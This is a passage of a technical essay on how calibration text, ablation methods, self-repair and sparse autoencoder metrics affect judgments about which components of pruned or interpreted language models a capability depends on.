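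With Wanda, too, differences between capabilities can cancel out in overall retention. Calibration on C4, Wikipedia or either of two mathematics sets gave overall retention between 34.0% and 34.9%, but depending on the calibration text, retention varied by about 7 points for general tasks, 7 for code and 6 for mathematics.

An engineer may not have suitable text for every capability. Xu and colleagues had the intact model write samples for each one, then kept those with little repetition and a suitable perplexity. With SparseGPT at 60% sparsity, Llama's overall retention was 57.1% with its own text and 58.8% with the balanced set of real text. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 75.8% and 74.0%. Someone still has to list the capabilities, and the model writes no samples for any that are left out.

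### Perplexity as a measure of compressed models

The text used in the second step, measuring the pruned model, is often general too. Jaiswal and colleagues doubted that perplexity was enough to evaluate compressed models, so in 2023 they introduced a set of tests called LLM-KICK. According to *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), Jaiswal's team found that pruning could seriously harm performance on tasks that require knowledge while leaving perplexity almost unchanged.

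Ye and colleagues tested six compression methods on Llama-3.1-8B with ten financial tasks. Some were classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Others required numerical answers from company reports and tables, often after several steps of calculation. All the methods that needed calibration data used WikiText at first, and the researchers measured perplexity on held-out WikiText.

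For classification, but not for numerical questions, ranking the models by perplexity gave the same order as ranking them by average drop in performance. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ, another quantization method, but did worse on all the numerical tasks. Wanda preserved much of the model's performance on classification but little of it on numerical questions.

Six methods are too few to estimate how often perplexity misleads. The classification and numerical tasks also differ in format. For classification, Ye and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible labels, but for numerical questions the model had to write its answer. The most heavily damaged model reached the 2,048-token limit on about 45% of the questions, usually repeating itself or drifting off the subject, while the intact model did so on fewer than 4%. Part of the drop in numerical performance is therefore a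 failure to finish answers rather than a loss of arithmetic ability. That failure matters to users, and perplexity on WikiText didn't reveal it.

Ye and colleagues then replaced WikiText as the calibration text with about the same number of tokens from the ten tasks' training examples, written in the format of the tests. Most tasks improved under both pruning methods, whereas switching to C4 brought no consistent gain. Quantization had done less damage than pruning, and changing the text made little difference to the quantized models. Since the new examples changed both the subject and the format, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the financial content and how much from the test format.

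Across 90 combinations of method and task, the damage under WikiText had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the later recovery. This figure is somewhat inflated, because damage (the intact model's score minus the WikiText score) and recovery (the new score minus the WikiText score) both go up if chance makes the WikiText score too low. But chance can't account for a collapse of 40 points, so it still seems sensible to measure the damage on the target task before putting effort into special calibration text.

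### Testing a single component after pruning

Removing half of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B deletes about 3,000 experts at once. The large GSM8K gap between the models pruned with the two calibration texts shows that the choice of experts matters, but the gap is the combined effect of all the differences between those models. A few experts might account for nearly all of it, or hundreds might each contribute a little.

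High calibration scores measure activity, so they don't show that an expert is responsible for a capability. An expert that is active on mathematics text might handle calculation, or it might handle digits, equation formatting or phrases common in solutions. A researcher could start with the experts selected using mathematics text but not using WikiText, then remove each one separately from the intact model and measure the effect on mathematics and on control tasks. This could still miss experts that can compensate for each other's removal, a problem that Michel and colleagues encountered with attention heads.

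Calling an expert dispensable also requires naming the tasks. With mathematics examples for calibration, DeepSeek-R1 lost half its experts and did slightly better than before on AIME. Dong and colleagues then tested that pruned model on other subjects. They also made a version with calibration examples from all the subjects, giving each an equal share of the total score. The results are in percent:

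| Test | Full model | Mathematics calibration | Mixed calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.3 | 46.1 | 57.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 70.9 | 46.9 | 70.4 |
| USMLE (medicine) | 92.7 | 46.4 | 91.2 |
| FinanceIQ | 82.1 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| AgentBench-OS (operating a computer) | 40.5 | 3.5 | 34.2 |

Pruning calibrated on mathematics alone removed half the model's accuracy on medical questions and nearly all its ability to operate a computer. An engineer who also tested only on mathematics would have missed this. Calibrating on the mixture prevented most of the damage but did not help with finance, even though the mixture included financial examples. When calibrated on finance examples alone, the pruned model scored 78.8% on the finance test. Pruning kept only 128 experts in each layer, and with the mixture it evidently removed experts needed for finance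 and kept ones that scored higher on other subjects.

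## How the method of removal and compensation change the result

When researchers remove a component, they have to choose what the later layers receive in place of its output. That choice can determine whether the component looks essential or dispensable, even with the same tokens and metric. The later layers can also compensate for the removal, which hides part of the damage.

### Replacement values

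Four replacements are common, and each answers a different question:

| Method | What replaces the component's output | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | How well does the model do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | Its average output over a chosen set of texts | Does the model need the output to vary from one input to another? |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another input | What happens if the component supplies information about the wrong input? |
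| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest loss | How well could the model do without any information from the component? |

Suppose that an attention head writes along one direction in the residual stream, with a strength of 9.8 on half of all tokens and 10.2 on the other half. The later layers have adapted to a value near 10, and replacing the true strength h with a raises the loss by 0.02 × (a − h)² nats. The average rises are then:

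| Method | Replacement strength | Average rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 10 | 0.0008 |
| Resample | 9.8 or 10.2 at random | 0.0016 |

Optimal ablation also gives 0.0008 here, because the mean is the best constant when the damage grows with the square of the error. All of these results are correct. The model needs the vector but hardly needs a head to compute it, so an engineer could delete the head and add a stored copy of its mean output to the stream instead.

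The constant part of a head's output can also hide a specialised function. If the same head also copies surnames, and losing that function raises the loss by another 3 nats on one token in 500, zeroing the head raises the loss by about 5 nats on those tokens and 2 nats everywhere else. The head then looks generally important. Mean ablation raises the loss by about 3 nats on those tokens and hardly at all elsewhere, so the head looks specific to surnames.

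Mean ablation can miss a component that matters, depending on the text used to compute the mean. For example, a component might write the same signal on every arithmetic problem, which later layers use to predict that a number comes next. Its mean output over arithmetic problems contains that signal, so replacing the output with this mean doesn't hurt performance. A mean over general text would mostly lack the signal, so replacing the output with that mean would hurt performance.

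An informal 2026 test on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, shows how far the methods can disagree. The goal was to find which attention heads in one layer drive an internal feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 lowered the feature's activation by 57%, far more than zeroing any other head listed in the results. With mean ablation, removing head 3 raised the activation by 7%, and the largest change was a 14% rise from removing head 2. This was one small experiment on artificial prompts, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often.

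### Missing information and false information

Resample ablation can add misleading information as well as remove the original information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all of the model's activations with their means, the model chose the right sport about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to zero because those activations pointed to the wrong sport.

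Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that never occurred in training. They designed optimal ablation to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible:

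a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss when a replaces the component's output

They measure loss as the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions and search for a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

Li and Janson call this choice canonical "in a certain sense". They argue that a component's importance should reflect the best performance the model could have achieved without it. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all use replacements that carry no information about the current input. If one of them does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing, since both remove the same information.

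No such method can give a lower loss than the optimal constant, because a random replacement gives an average of the losses that fixed values would give, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the task of naming the person who receives an object. They also tested counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activations with those from the same sentence with different names. Because most of the sentence stays the same, this replacement is less likely to disrupt the model's computation.

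| Method | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of loss under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, which substitutes the best constant, and mean ablation did three times as much. Optimal ablation was bound to give the lowest loss of the four methods, so these ratios show how much spoofing the other methods add but don't prove that its ranking is better. The correlations are more informative. Zeroing had a correlation of 0.590 with counterfactual ablation, so the two methods rank the components in substantially different orders, which matters to an engineer who deletes the lowest-ranked ones. Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard,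 though, because its replacement still contains information about the sentence.

The ablation method also affects how small a circuit can be and still appear to work. Li and Janson searched for 1,000-connection circuits that could do the naming task with everything else ablated. The loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. They see this as evidence that earlier methods understated what small circuits can do. But fitting the constants might also switch on mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think it's unlikely for complex tasks, since many idle mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

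A fitted constant can carry information about the task as a whole. If 60% of the answers in a yes-or-no test are "yes", the best constant may favour "yes". A researcher should therefore fit the constant on one set of examples, measure the damage on another, and balance the answers in both sets.

Optimal ablation takes more computation than using a mean, and constants that are easier to compute are sometimes nearly as good. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced random halves of the individual values that attention heads compute with zeros, means, resampled values or each unit's most common value, which they call its peak. In Mistral 7B, the loss on general text rose by 0.46 nats with peaks, 0.54 with means, 0.60 with zeros and between 2.6 and 4.0 with resampling.

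All the methods removed the same units, so spoofing is the likely reason for the gap. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which probably made the mismatch worse than resampling from similar sentences would. The ranking of the methods also depended on the model. In RoBERTa, which fills in masked words, values from random tokens gave the lowest loss once 90% of the units were removed.

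### Self-repair

Even with a good replacement, the rise in loss may understate what a component does, because later components can change in ways that partly make up for the ablated one. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it for single attention heads in seven models, on text like the models' training data, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

They compared two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the right token's logit by writing to the residual stream, without help from later components. To measure the total effect, they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, let the rest of the model run, and recorded the change in the right token's logit. Then

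self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. If the replacement output has no direct effect on the logit, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss.

For many heads in Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens, removing the head lowered the logit by less on average than the head's direct effect. The logit usually still fell, so repair was incomplete. Rushing and Nanda give no overall percentage for repair because the amount varied too much between heads and tokens. For a single head, later components restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the head had contributed on others, where the model did better without it. Some heads had large direct effects that showed no clear relation to the damage from removing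 them.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, the step that rescales the stream before the model computes its logits. The model divides the stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with other components shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and the remaining logits grow. For a head with nothing but this step after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

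If the original logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling has offset more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, on the tokens where that effect is largest. They treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

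This kind of repair largely disappears if the researcher scores the logit difference instead. Suppose a wrong answer had a logit of 13 and the head didn't affect it directly. Rescaling raises it to 13.26, while the right answer falls from 15 to 14.79. The gap shrinks by 0.47, from 2 to 1.53, which is almost the whole direct effect.

The replacement value also affects rescaling. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The factor S fell on every token with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resampling. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had helped predict that token. They advise against zero ablation for this reason, and also suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed.

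Repair can also come from a later component that had been cancelling part of the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like this in several models, though different neurons did it on different prompts. The head's net contribution was only ever 0.3, so its direct effect overstates its importance, and no other component has taken over its function.

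### Backup components on a targeted metric

Scoring only the capability tokens doesn't solve the problem, because repair can happen at exactly those tokens. Suppose that head A adds 2 to the logit difference on a naming task, and head B adds 1.9 only when A is missing:

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – |
| A | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 3.0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 2.0 |

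Both heads look dispensable when removed one at a time, even though the text, tokens and output are well chosen. Removing both cuts the model's lead for the right name by two thirds. This drop is 1.9 larger than the sum of the separate drops, which is the amount B made up when only the other head was removed.

GPT-2 small has heads like these in its circuit for the naming task. "Name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and later "backup" heads take over when the name movers are ablated. Rushing and Nanda point out that the backups also copy names in ordinary text, so they are active even without ablation. When the researchers gave the backups the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names too. One possible explanation is that the name movers normally signal that a name has already been copied, and the backups act only when that signal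 is missing. Rushing and Nanda regard this as speculative and add that some heads, such as induction heads, don't seem to undergo self-repair.

Removing several components at once (joint ablation) exposes a backup if the group includes both the main component and its backup. Testing every pair takes a lot of compute, since the 1,056 components that Keng and Sun ranked in Llama-3.1-8B form 557,040 pairs. Pairs may also be too small, because a function may have more than one backup. Removing a large group also does general damage, so its effect needs to be compared with the effect of removing control groups of the same size.

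Direct effects can narrow the search. In the example, A has a direct effect of 2 in the intact model but a total effect of only 0.1, and this mismatch makes it worth studying further. When the researcher removes A and measures the other heads again, B's direct effect rises from 0 to 1.9, so B is probably the backup. The researcher can then test that explanation by removing both. This search would still miss Gather Heads and other components that work only through later ones.

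Partial repair matters less when searching for the few most important components. Rushing and Nanda note that importance is very unevenly distributed, so a head far more important than the others usually stays near the top even if repair hides half its effect. The risk is greatest for borderline components and for those with nearly complete backups, which pruning is also most likely to delete.

### One circuit, several scores

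Tests of whole circuits involve the same choices. The naming circuit in GPT-2 small originally had a faithfulness score of 87%. The score is

faithfulness = 100 × logit difference with only the circuit intact / logit difference of the full model

To obtain the 87%, the researchers who published the circuit replaced heads outside it with their mean outputs, and treated each token position separately. Miller and colleagues changed one part of this procedure at a time:

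| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace with resampled outputs instead of means | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring those specified in the circuit | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the mean | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

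In this kind of test, whole heads are called nodes and the connections between them are called edges. If a researcher ablates only nodes, each head in the circuit still receives the output of every earlier head in the circuit, even through connections that the proposed circuit leaves out. Ablating edges removes those connections too, so it is the stricter test of this circuit, which its discoverers specified as a set of edges.

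With edges and specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%. The isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, so the test had removed something that normally weakens that preference. A score that far above 100% looks like an improvement, but it means the circuit failed to reproduce the model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a more extreme case, a circuit in Pythia-70m whose logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's.

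The order of averaging and dividing matters because the full model is more confident on some prompts than others. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Averaging the ratios for each prompt, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%.

Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Dividing by a very small number probably explains some of this variation. If the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%, although the circuit has only turned a near tie into a clear preference. But even without the outliers, the average was a poor guide to many prompts, because the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. This agrees with the large worst-case errors that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso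 found in the same circuit.

The removal method can change which circuit is correct. One example is a tiny transformer whose workings are known because its weights were set by a program instead of by training. It computes the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input of a given length. Zeroing that connection destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the connection, but resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

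Earlier researchers tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model and found that none fully recovered the correct circuit. They had defined that circuit using zero ablation, but the search methods used resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and searched for edges throughout, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. The methods had appeared to fail because their results were compared with a circuit defined in a different way.

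### Reporting an importance value

The seven earlier circuit studies that Miller and colleagues compared all used different procedures. A result such as "removing this head raises the loss by 0.3 nats" therefore can't be compared with another unless the researcher also gives the replacement value. This includes the text used to compute a mean or a fitted constant, or how the researcher chose the other inputs for resampling.

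The result depends just as much on whether the researcher removed a whole layer, a head or one connection between heads, and on whether they removed it at every token or only at some. A head may be essential at earlier tokens in a prompt but not at the end. If zero and mean ablation give different results, reporting both is more useful than choosing one, because the difference shows how much of the measured importance comes from the part of the component's output that hardly changes across inputs.

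## What the loss-recovered score leaves out for sparse autoencoders

Researchers also replace activations when they evaluate a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic version in two steps:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. Each item on the list, called a latent, has a direction (a column of W_D) and a strength (its entry in h). ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The training objective adds the squared error of the reconstruction to a penalty on the total strength of the latents, so most latents stay at zero on any one token. Many latents respond to a recognisable concept, which makes them attractive components to ablate. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the difference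 x − x̂ is the error.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

To find out how much the error matters, researchers put x̂ in place of x, let the rest of the model run and measure the next-token loss. They usually convert the result into a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_reconstructed) / (L_deleted − L_original)

L_original is the intact model's loss, L_reconstructed is the loss when x̂ replaces the activation, and L_deleted is the loss when zeros replace it. A score of 100% means that the reconstruction does not raise the average loss, and a score of 0% means that it raises the loss as much as zeros do.

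Suppose the original loss is 2.5 nats and zeroing the activations raises it to 10. An autoencoder that scores 99% still raises the average loss by 0.01 × 7.5 = 0.075 nats. That increase could be 0.075 nats on every token, or 3 nats on 2.5% of tokens and none on the rest. The earlier example of 3 nats on one token in 500 would lower the score by 0.08 percentage points.

The score is high partly because the baseline is so bad. Zeroing the residual stream in a middle layer erases everything the model has computed so far, including the identity of the current word. A reconstruction that preserved only the current word would score 53% if the model could reach a loss of 6 nats from that alone. A milder baseline gives lower scores. If replacing the activation with its average gave a loss of 5.5 nats, a reconstruction with a gap of 0.075 nats would score 97.5% instead of 99%.

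Reporting the raw gap, L_reconstructed − L_original, removes the baseline from the result. The gap is still an average, so the choice of tokens and text matters as much as it does for ablation. For example, Karvonen and colleagues compute loss recovered on web text cut into sequences of 128 tokens, which can't show damage to the model's use of more distant text.

A capability that ends up in the reconstruction error also distorts ablation experiments. If the researcher runs the model on x̂, the capability is already lost, so removing a latent can't damage it further. If they add the error back, the model can still get the information from the error. In both cases, every latent looks unnecessary for that capability.

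### Autoencoders trained on web text and on chats

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested whether an autoencoder trained on general text represents the refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour specific to chat. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer, about halfway through Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. They trained one on general text from the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. They put both datasets into the model's chat format, so the format can't explain the differences between the two autoencoders.

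| Training text | Test text | Loss recovered | Raw gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 96.18% | 0.390 |
| Web | Chat | 95.07% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Web | 93.66% | 0.616 |
| Web | Web | 97.11% | 0.280 |

On chat data, the two scores differ by about one percentage point, but the web autoencoder's raw loss gap is 29% larger (0.502 nats, compared with 0.390). Both gaps are large, raising perplexity by 65% and 48% respectively. On web text, the web autoencoder did better, so a researcher who tested only on general text would have picked it.

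Two more autoencoders, trained on the base version of the model, show how much the baseline can affect the score. The one trained and tested on the Pile scored 98.07%, against 97.11% for its counterpart in the chat model, so it appeared to leave a third less damage. But the two raised the loss by almost the same amount, 0.274 and 0.280 nats. These figures imply that the baseline, zeroing the activation, raised the loss by about 14 nats in the base model and 10 in the chat model. The base model's loss with zeros was therefore higher than uniform guessing would give.

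To test refusal itself, Kissane and colleagues used a direction in the residual stream that Arditi and colleagues had linked to it. They took the average activation at the last token of 64 harmful instructions and subtracted the average for 64 harmless ones. Then they passed the same activations through each autoencoder and computed the direction again from the reconstructions. With r as the original direction and r̂ as the reconstructed one, they measured

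relative error = ‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖²

The chat autoencoder had a much lower error, and its direction was closer in angle to the original. It did this with fewer active latents, averaging 57 per token on chat data compared with 75 for the web autoencoder.

They also checked how many latents it took to approximate the refusal direction. For each autoencoder, they took the k latents whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless instructions and fitted the combination that came closest to the direction. It took more than 32 latents from the web autoencoder to get closer than a single latent from the chat autoencoder. The chat autoencoder's top two latents were active at the end of harmful requests, while the web autoencoder's were often active at the end of the assistant's replies and on line breaks in text about chemistry.

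Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an autoencoder to devote one of its limited latents to them. Calibration text causes a similar problem in pruning, where experts that are inactive on the sample aren't protected from removal. The autoencoder's training text mattered more than the model it was trained on. An autoencoder trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. These preliminary results come from one small model, with one autoencoder per dataset, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

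In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported tests on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Its existing autoencoders were trained on web text in chat format, without any of the model's own replies. The team trained linear probes, which classify an activation using a weighted sum of its numbers, to detect harmful requests. Probes on raw activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even on datasets and jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around refusals) that were not in the training examples.

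They then trained probes on the reconstructions. The table shows how much performance dropped compared with probes on the raw activations, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation:

| Autoencoder | Drop on familiar kinds of prompt | Drop on new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstructions lost almost nothing on familiar prompts. On new kinds of prompt, the drop was 16 to 27 times as large, and further training on chat data recovered only about a fifth of it. The extra training helped more when a probe could use only one or a few latents, closing about half of the gap to the probe on raw activations. Training new autoencoders on chat data from scratch worked about as well as adapting the old ones.

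Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that probes limited to a few latents are a poor test of autoencoders. Even if the latents matched the model's concepts perfectly, such probes would generalise better only if classifiers that rely on fewer concepts generalise better. The objection is fair for the few-latent results, but the probes in the table could use the whole reconstruction, so their drop in performance is more direct evidence of lost information.

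Smith and colleagues concluded that research on autoencoders should focus much less on improving reconstruction for a given number of active latents. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly argues that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks researchers care about.

### Targeted scores in SAEBench

Loss recovered depends only on the reconstruction x̂, so it is unaffected by how the autoencoder divides x̂ among its latents. Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case of an autoencoder with unlimited latents that uses one at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing each one as its own latent, without revealing the concepts that activations share. A researcher looking for a latent to ablate therefore needs a score for the latents themselves.

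SAEBench combines eight measures, including loss recovered. Karvonen and colleagues applied them to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

Sparse probing is one of the targeted measures. For a labelled concept, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, researchers find the k latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. They train a classifier on those latents alone and measure its accuracy on new examples. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single latent tracks the concept well. The original version covers 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, product reviews, news topics, and human and programming languages.

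Sparse probing measures what a latent correlates with, but not whether other latents carry the same information. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests this by ablation. The researchers take several classes, such as five professions, and train a linear probe for each. For every class i, they find the latents that contribute most to its probe, set them to zero and measure how far the accuracy of every probe falls. Writing drop_ij for the fall in probe j after removing the latents for class i,

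TPP = mean of drop_ij where i = j − mean of drop_ij where i ≠ j

TPP measures specificity. If removing each class's latents lowers the accuracy of its own probe by 20 points and the other probes by 3, the score is 0.17, but if it lowers all of them by 20 points, the score is zero. The reconstruction error is added back when the latents are zeroed, so a class whose information is mostly in the error also scores badly.

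However, TPP doesn't test whether the model uses this information. Karvonen and colleagues compute it from stored activations without running the model's later layers, so a latent could be essential to a probe that detects accountants and have no effect on what the model writes.

Autoencoders that reconstructed activations better didn't reliably get better targeted scores. The clearest case was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns nested sets of latents so that the smaller sets can reconstruct the activation alone. In Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading types, but with 40 to 200 active latents it did best on several other measures, including sparse probing and TPP. Standard ReLU autoencoders had the worst loss recovered, but the largest of them, with more than 200 active latents, did best at sparse probing with one latent.

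Enlarging the autoencoders from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered but made most types worse at isolating concepts. One reason may be that a large autoencoder splits a concept into many narrow latents. Another possible reason is absorption, where a latent for words starting with S stays inactive on some of those words because a more specific latent already covers them. Using one latent instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty and needn't harm the reconstruction, but a researcher who ablates the "starts with S" latent will miss those words.

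One result raised doubts about TPP. Autoencoders trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights scored higher than those trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues caution against comparing the two because probes on the random model start from lower accuracy. This doesn't fully explain the result, since lower starting accuracy leaves less room for accuracy to fall, though weaker probes may be easier to disrupt.

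### Testing the metrics against known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so a misleadingly high score on real activations could go unnoticed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) avoided this problem with artificial activations. Each was a sum of a few directions from 16,384 known ones, some much more common than others. Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, trained 35 autoencoders of five types on these activations and compared their benchmark scores with their true quality.

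To measure true quality, he paired each latent with a different known direction and averaged the similarity within pairs:

quality = average of |cos(latent's direction, matching true direction)|

Each autoencoder had 4,096 latents, so Chanin expected it to learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. He used the rarer ones as a control. A good metric should track quality on features that the autoencoder had room to learn, but not on the others. The table shows rank correlations between each metric and true quality:

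| Metric | Latents used or removed | Common features | Rare features (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP | 100 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Sparse probing tracked quality reasonably well and mostly passed the control. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder scored above 99%, even though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing did better on concepts built from two or three features, such as "either of these two is active", where scores with 16 latents had a correlation of 0.87 with true quality.

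TPP had essentially no correlation with quality when Chanin removed ten latents, the setting he treats as standard. With only 35 autoencoders, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3, but a strong positive one is unlikely. Removing more latents improved the correlation, though it was always higher for features the autoencoders weren't expected to learn. Chanin also measured quality by whether latents are active at the same times as the true features. By that measure, better autoencoders tended to have lower TPP scores at all three settings.

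TPP also behaved oddly on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. When Chanin removed 50 or more latents, the score fell during training for every autoencoder he tested, as if training made them worse. The score was also noisy. He evaluated one autoencoder five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores would have to be to count as a real difference. This threshold was 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents, where the average score was only 0.094, and 0.012 for sparse probing with five latents, where the average was 0.852.

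These results weaken part of the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, because their lead on TPP may mean little. A related SAEBench measure, which tests how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, also failed several of Chanin's checks. Their lead in sparse probing is better evidence, although Karvonen and colleagues found that the scores were close together.

The most reliable targeted metric in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Even this version had trouble separating similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka type three times each and found that only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction scores therefore have the real advantage of being precise enough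 to detect small differences, even if those differences aren't the ones that matter for a given capability.

The artificial activations are simpler than a real model's, which may not be sums of separate features at all, so a metric that passes Chanin's test may still fail on language models. Failing the test is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a metric on a real model if it can't identify good latents even when the answer is known. A targeted metric needs its own validation before a researcher uses it to choose an autoencoder or a latent, including cases with known answers, controls where it should find nothing, and repeated runs to measure its noise.

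## Searching for capability-specific components and confirming them

A large language model can have a thousand or more attention heads, so a researcher usually has to search for the ones a capability depends on. A search over that many candidates always puts some head at the top of the list, even if no head is specific to the capability. The checks that follow the search are therefore as important as the search. A targeted audit goes in this order:

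1. Define the capability by choosing tasks that require it and control tasks that don't.
2. Search for components whose removal lowers the score on the target tasks.
3. Remove the selected components again and score the model on new data.
4. Remove other components, matched in number and position, and compare the damage.
5. If the claim is that the components perform a particular function, test that function directly.

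The researcher should choose the control tasks before searching. Otherwise it's easy to favour tasks that the selected components happen not to affect.

### Choosing control tasks

A control task should resemble the target task in everything, including format, except the capability being tested. One of the top four components in Keng and Sun's medical-definition task was head L17H24, which has the same label as Bick and colleagues' Aggregate Head for lettered answers. The definition task also has lettered options, so this head may matter for the format rather than for medical vocabulary. Lettered questions without jargon would be a suitable control.

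Keng and Sun used this kind of control when they looked for components that recognise jargon in general. They kept components that ranked in the top 50 for identifying both medical and materials-science terms but not in the top 50 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They put the BoolQ questions into the same two-letter format. Only nine components met both conditions.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found a similar result on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In two small Llama models, removing a single head lowered WMDP accuracy to about chance but hardly affected the average score on HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Challenge. Accuracy on MMLU, which has nearly the same format as WMDP, also fell to about chance, so Bair and colleagues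 concluded that the head is used for knowledge-based multiple-choice questions in general. Without MMLU as a control, the head would have looked specific to hazardous knowledge.

### Ablating random sets of heads

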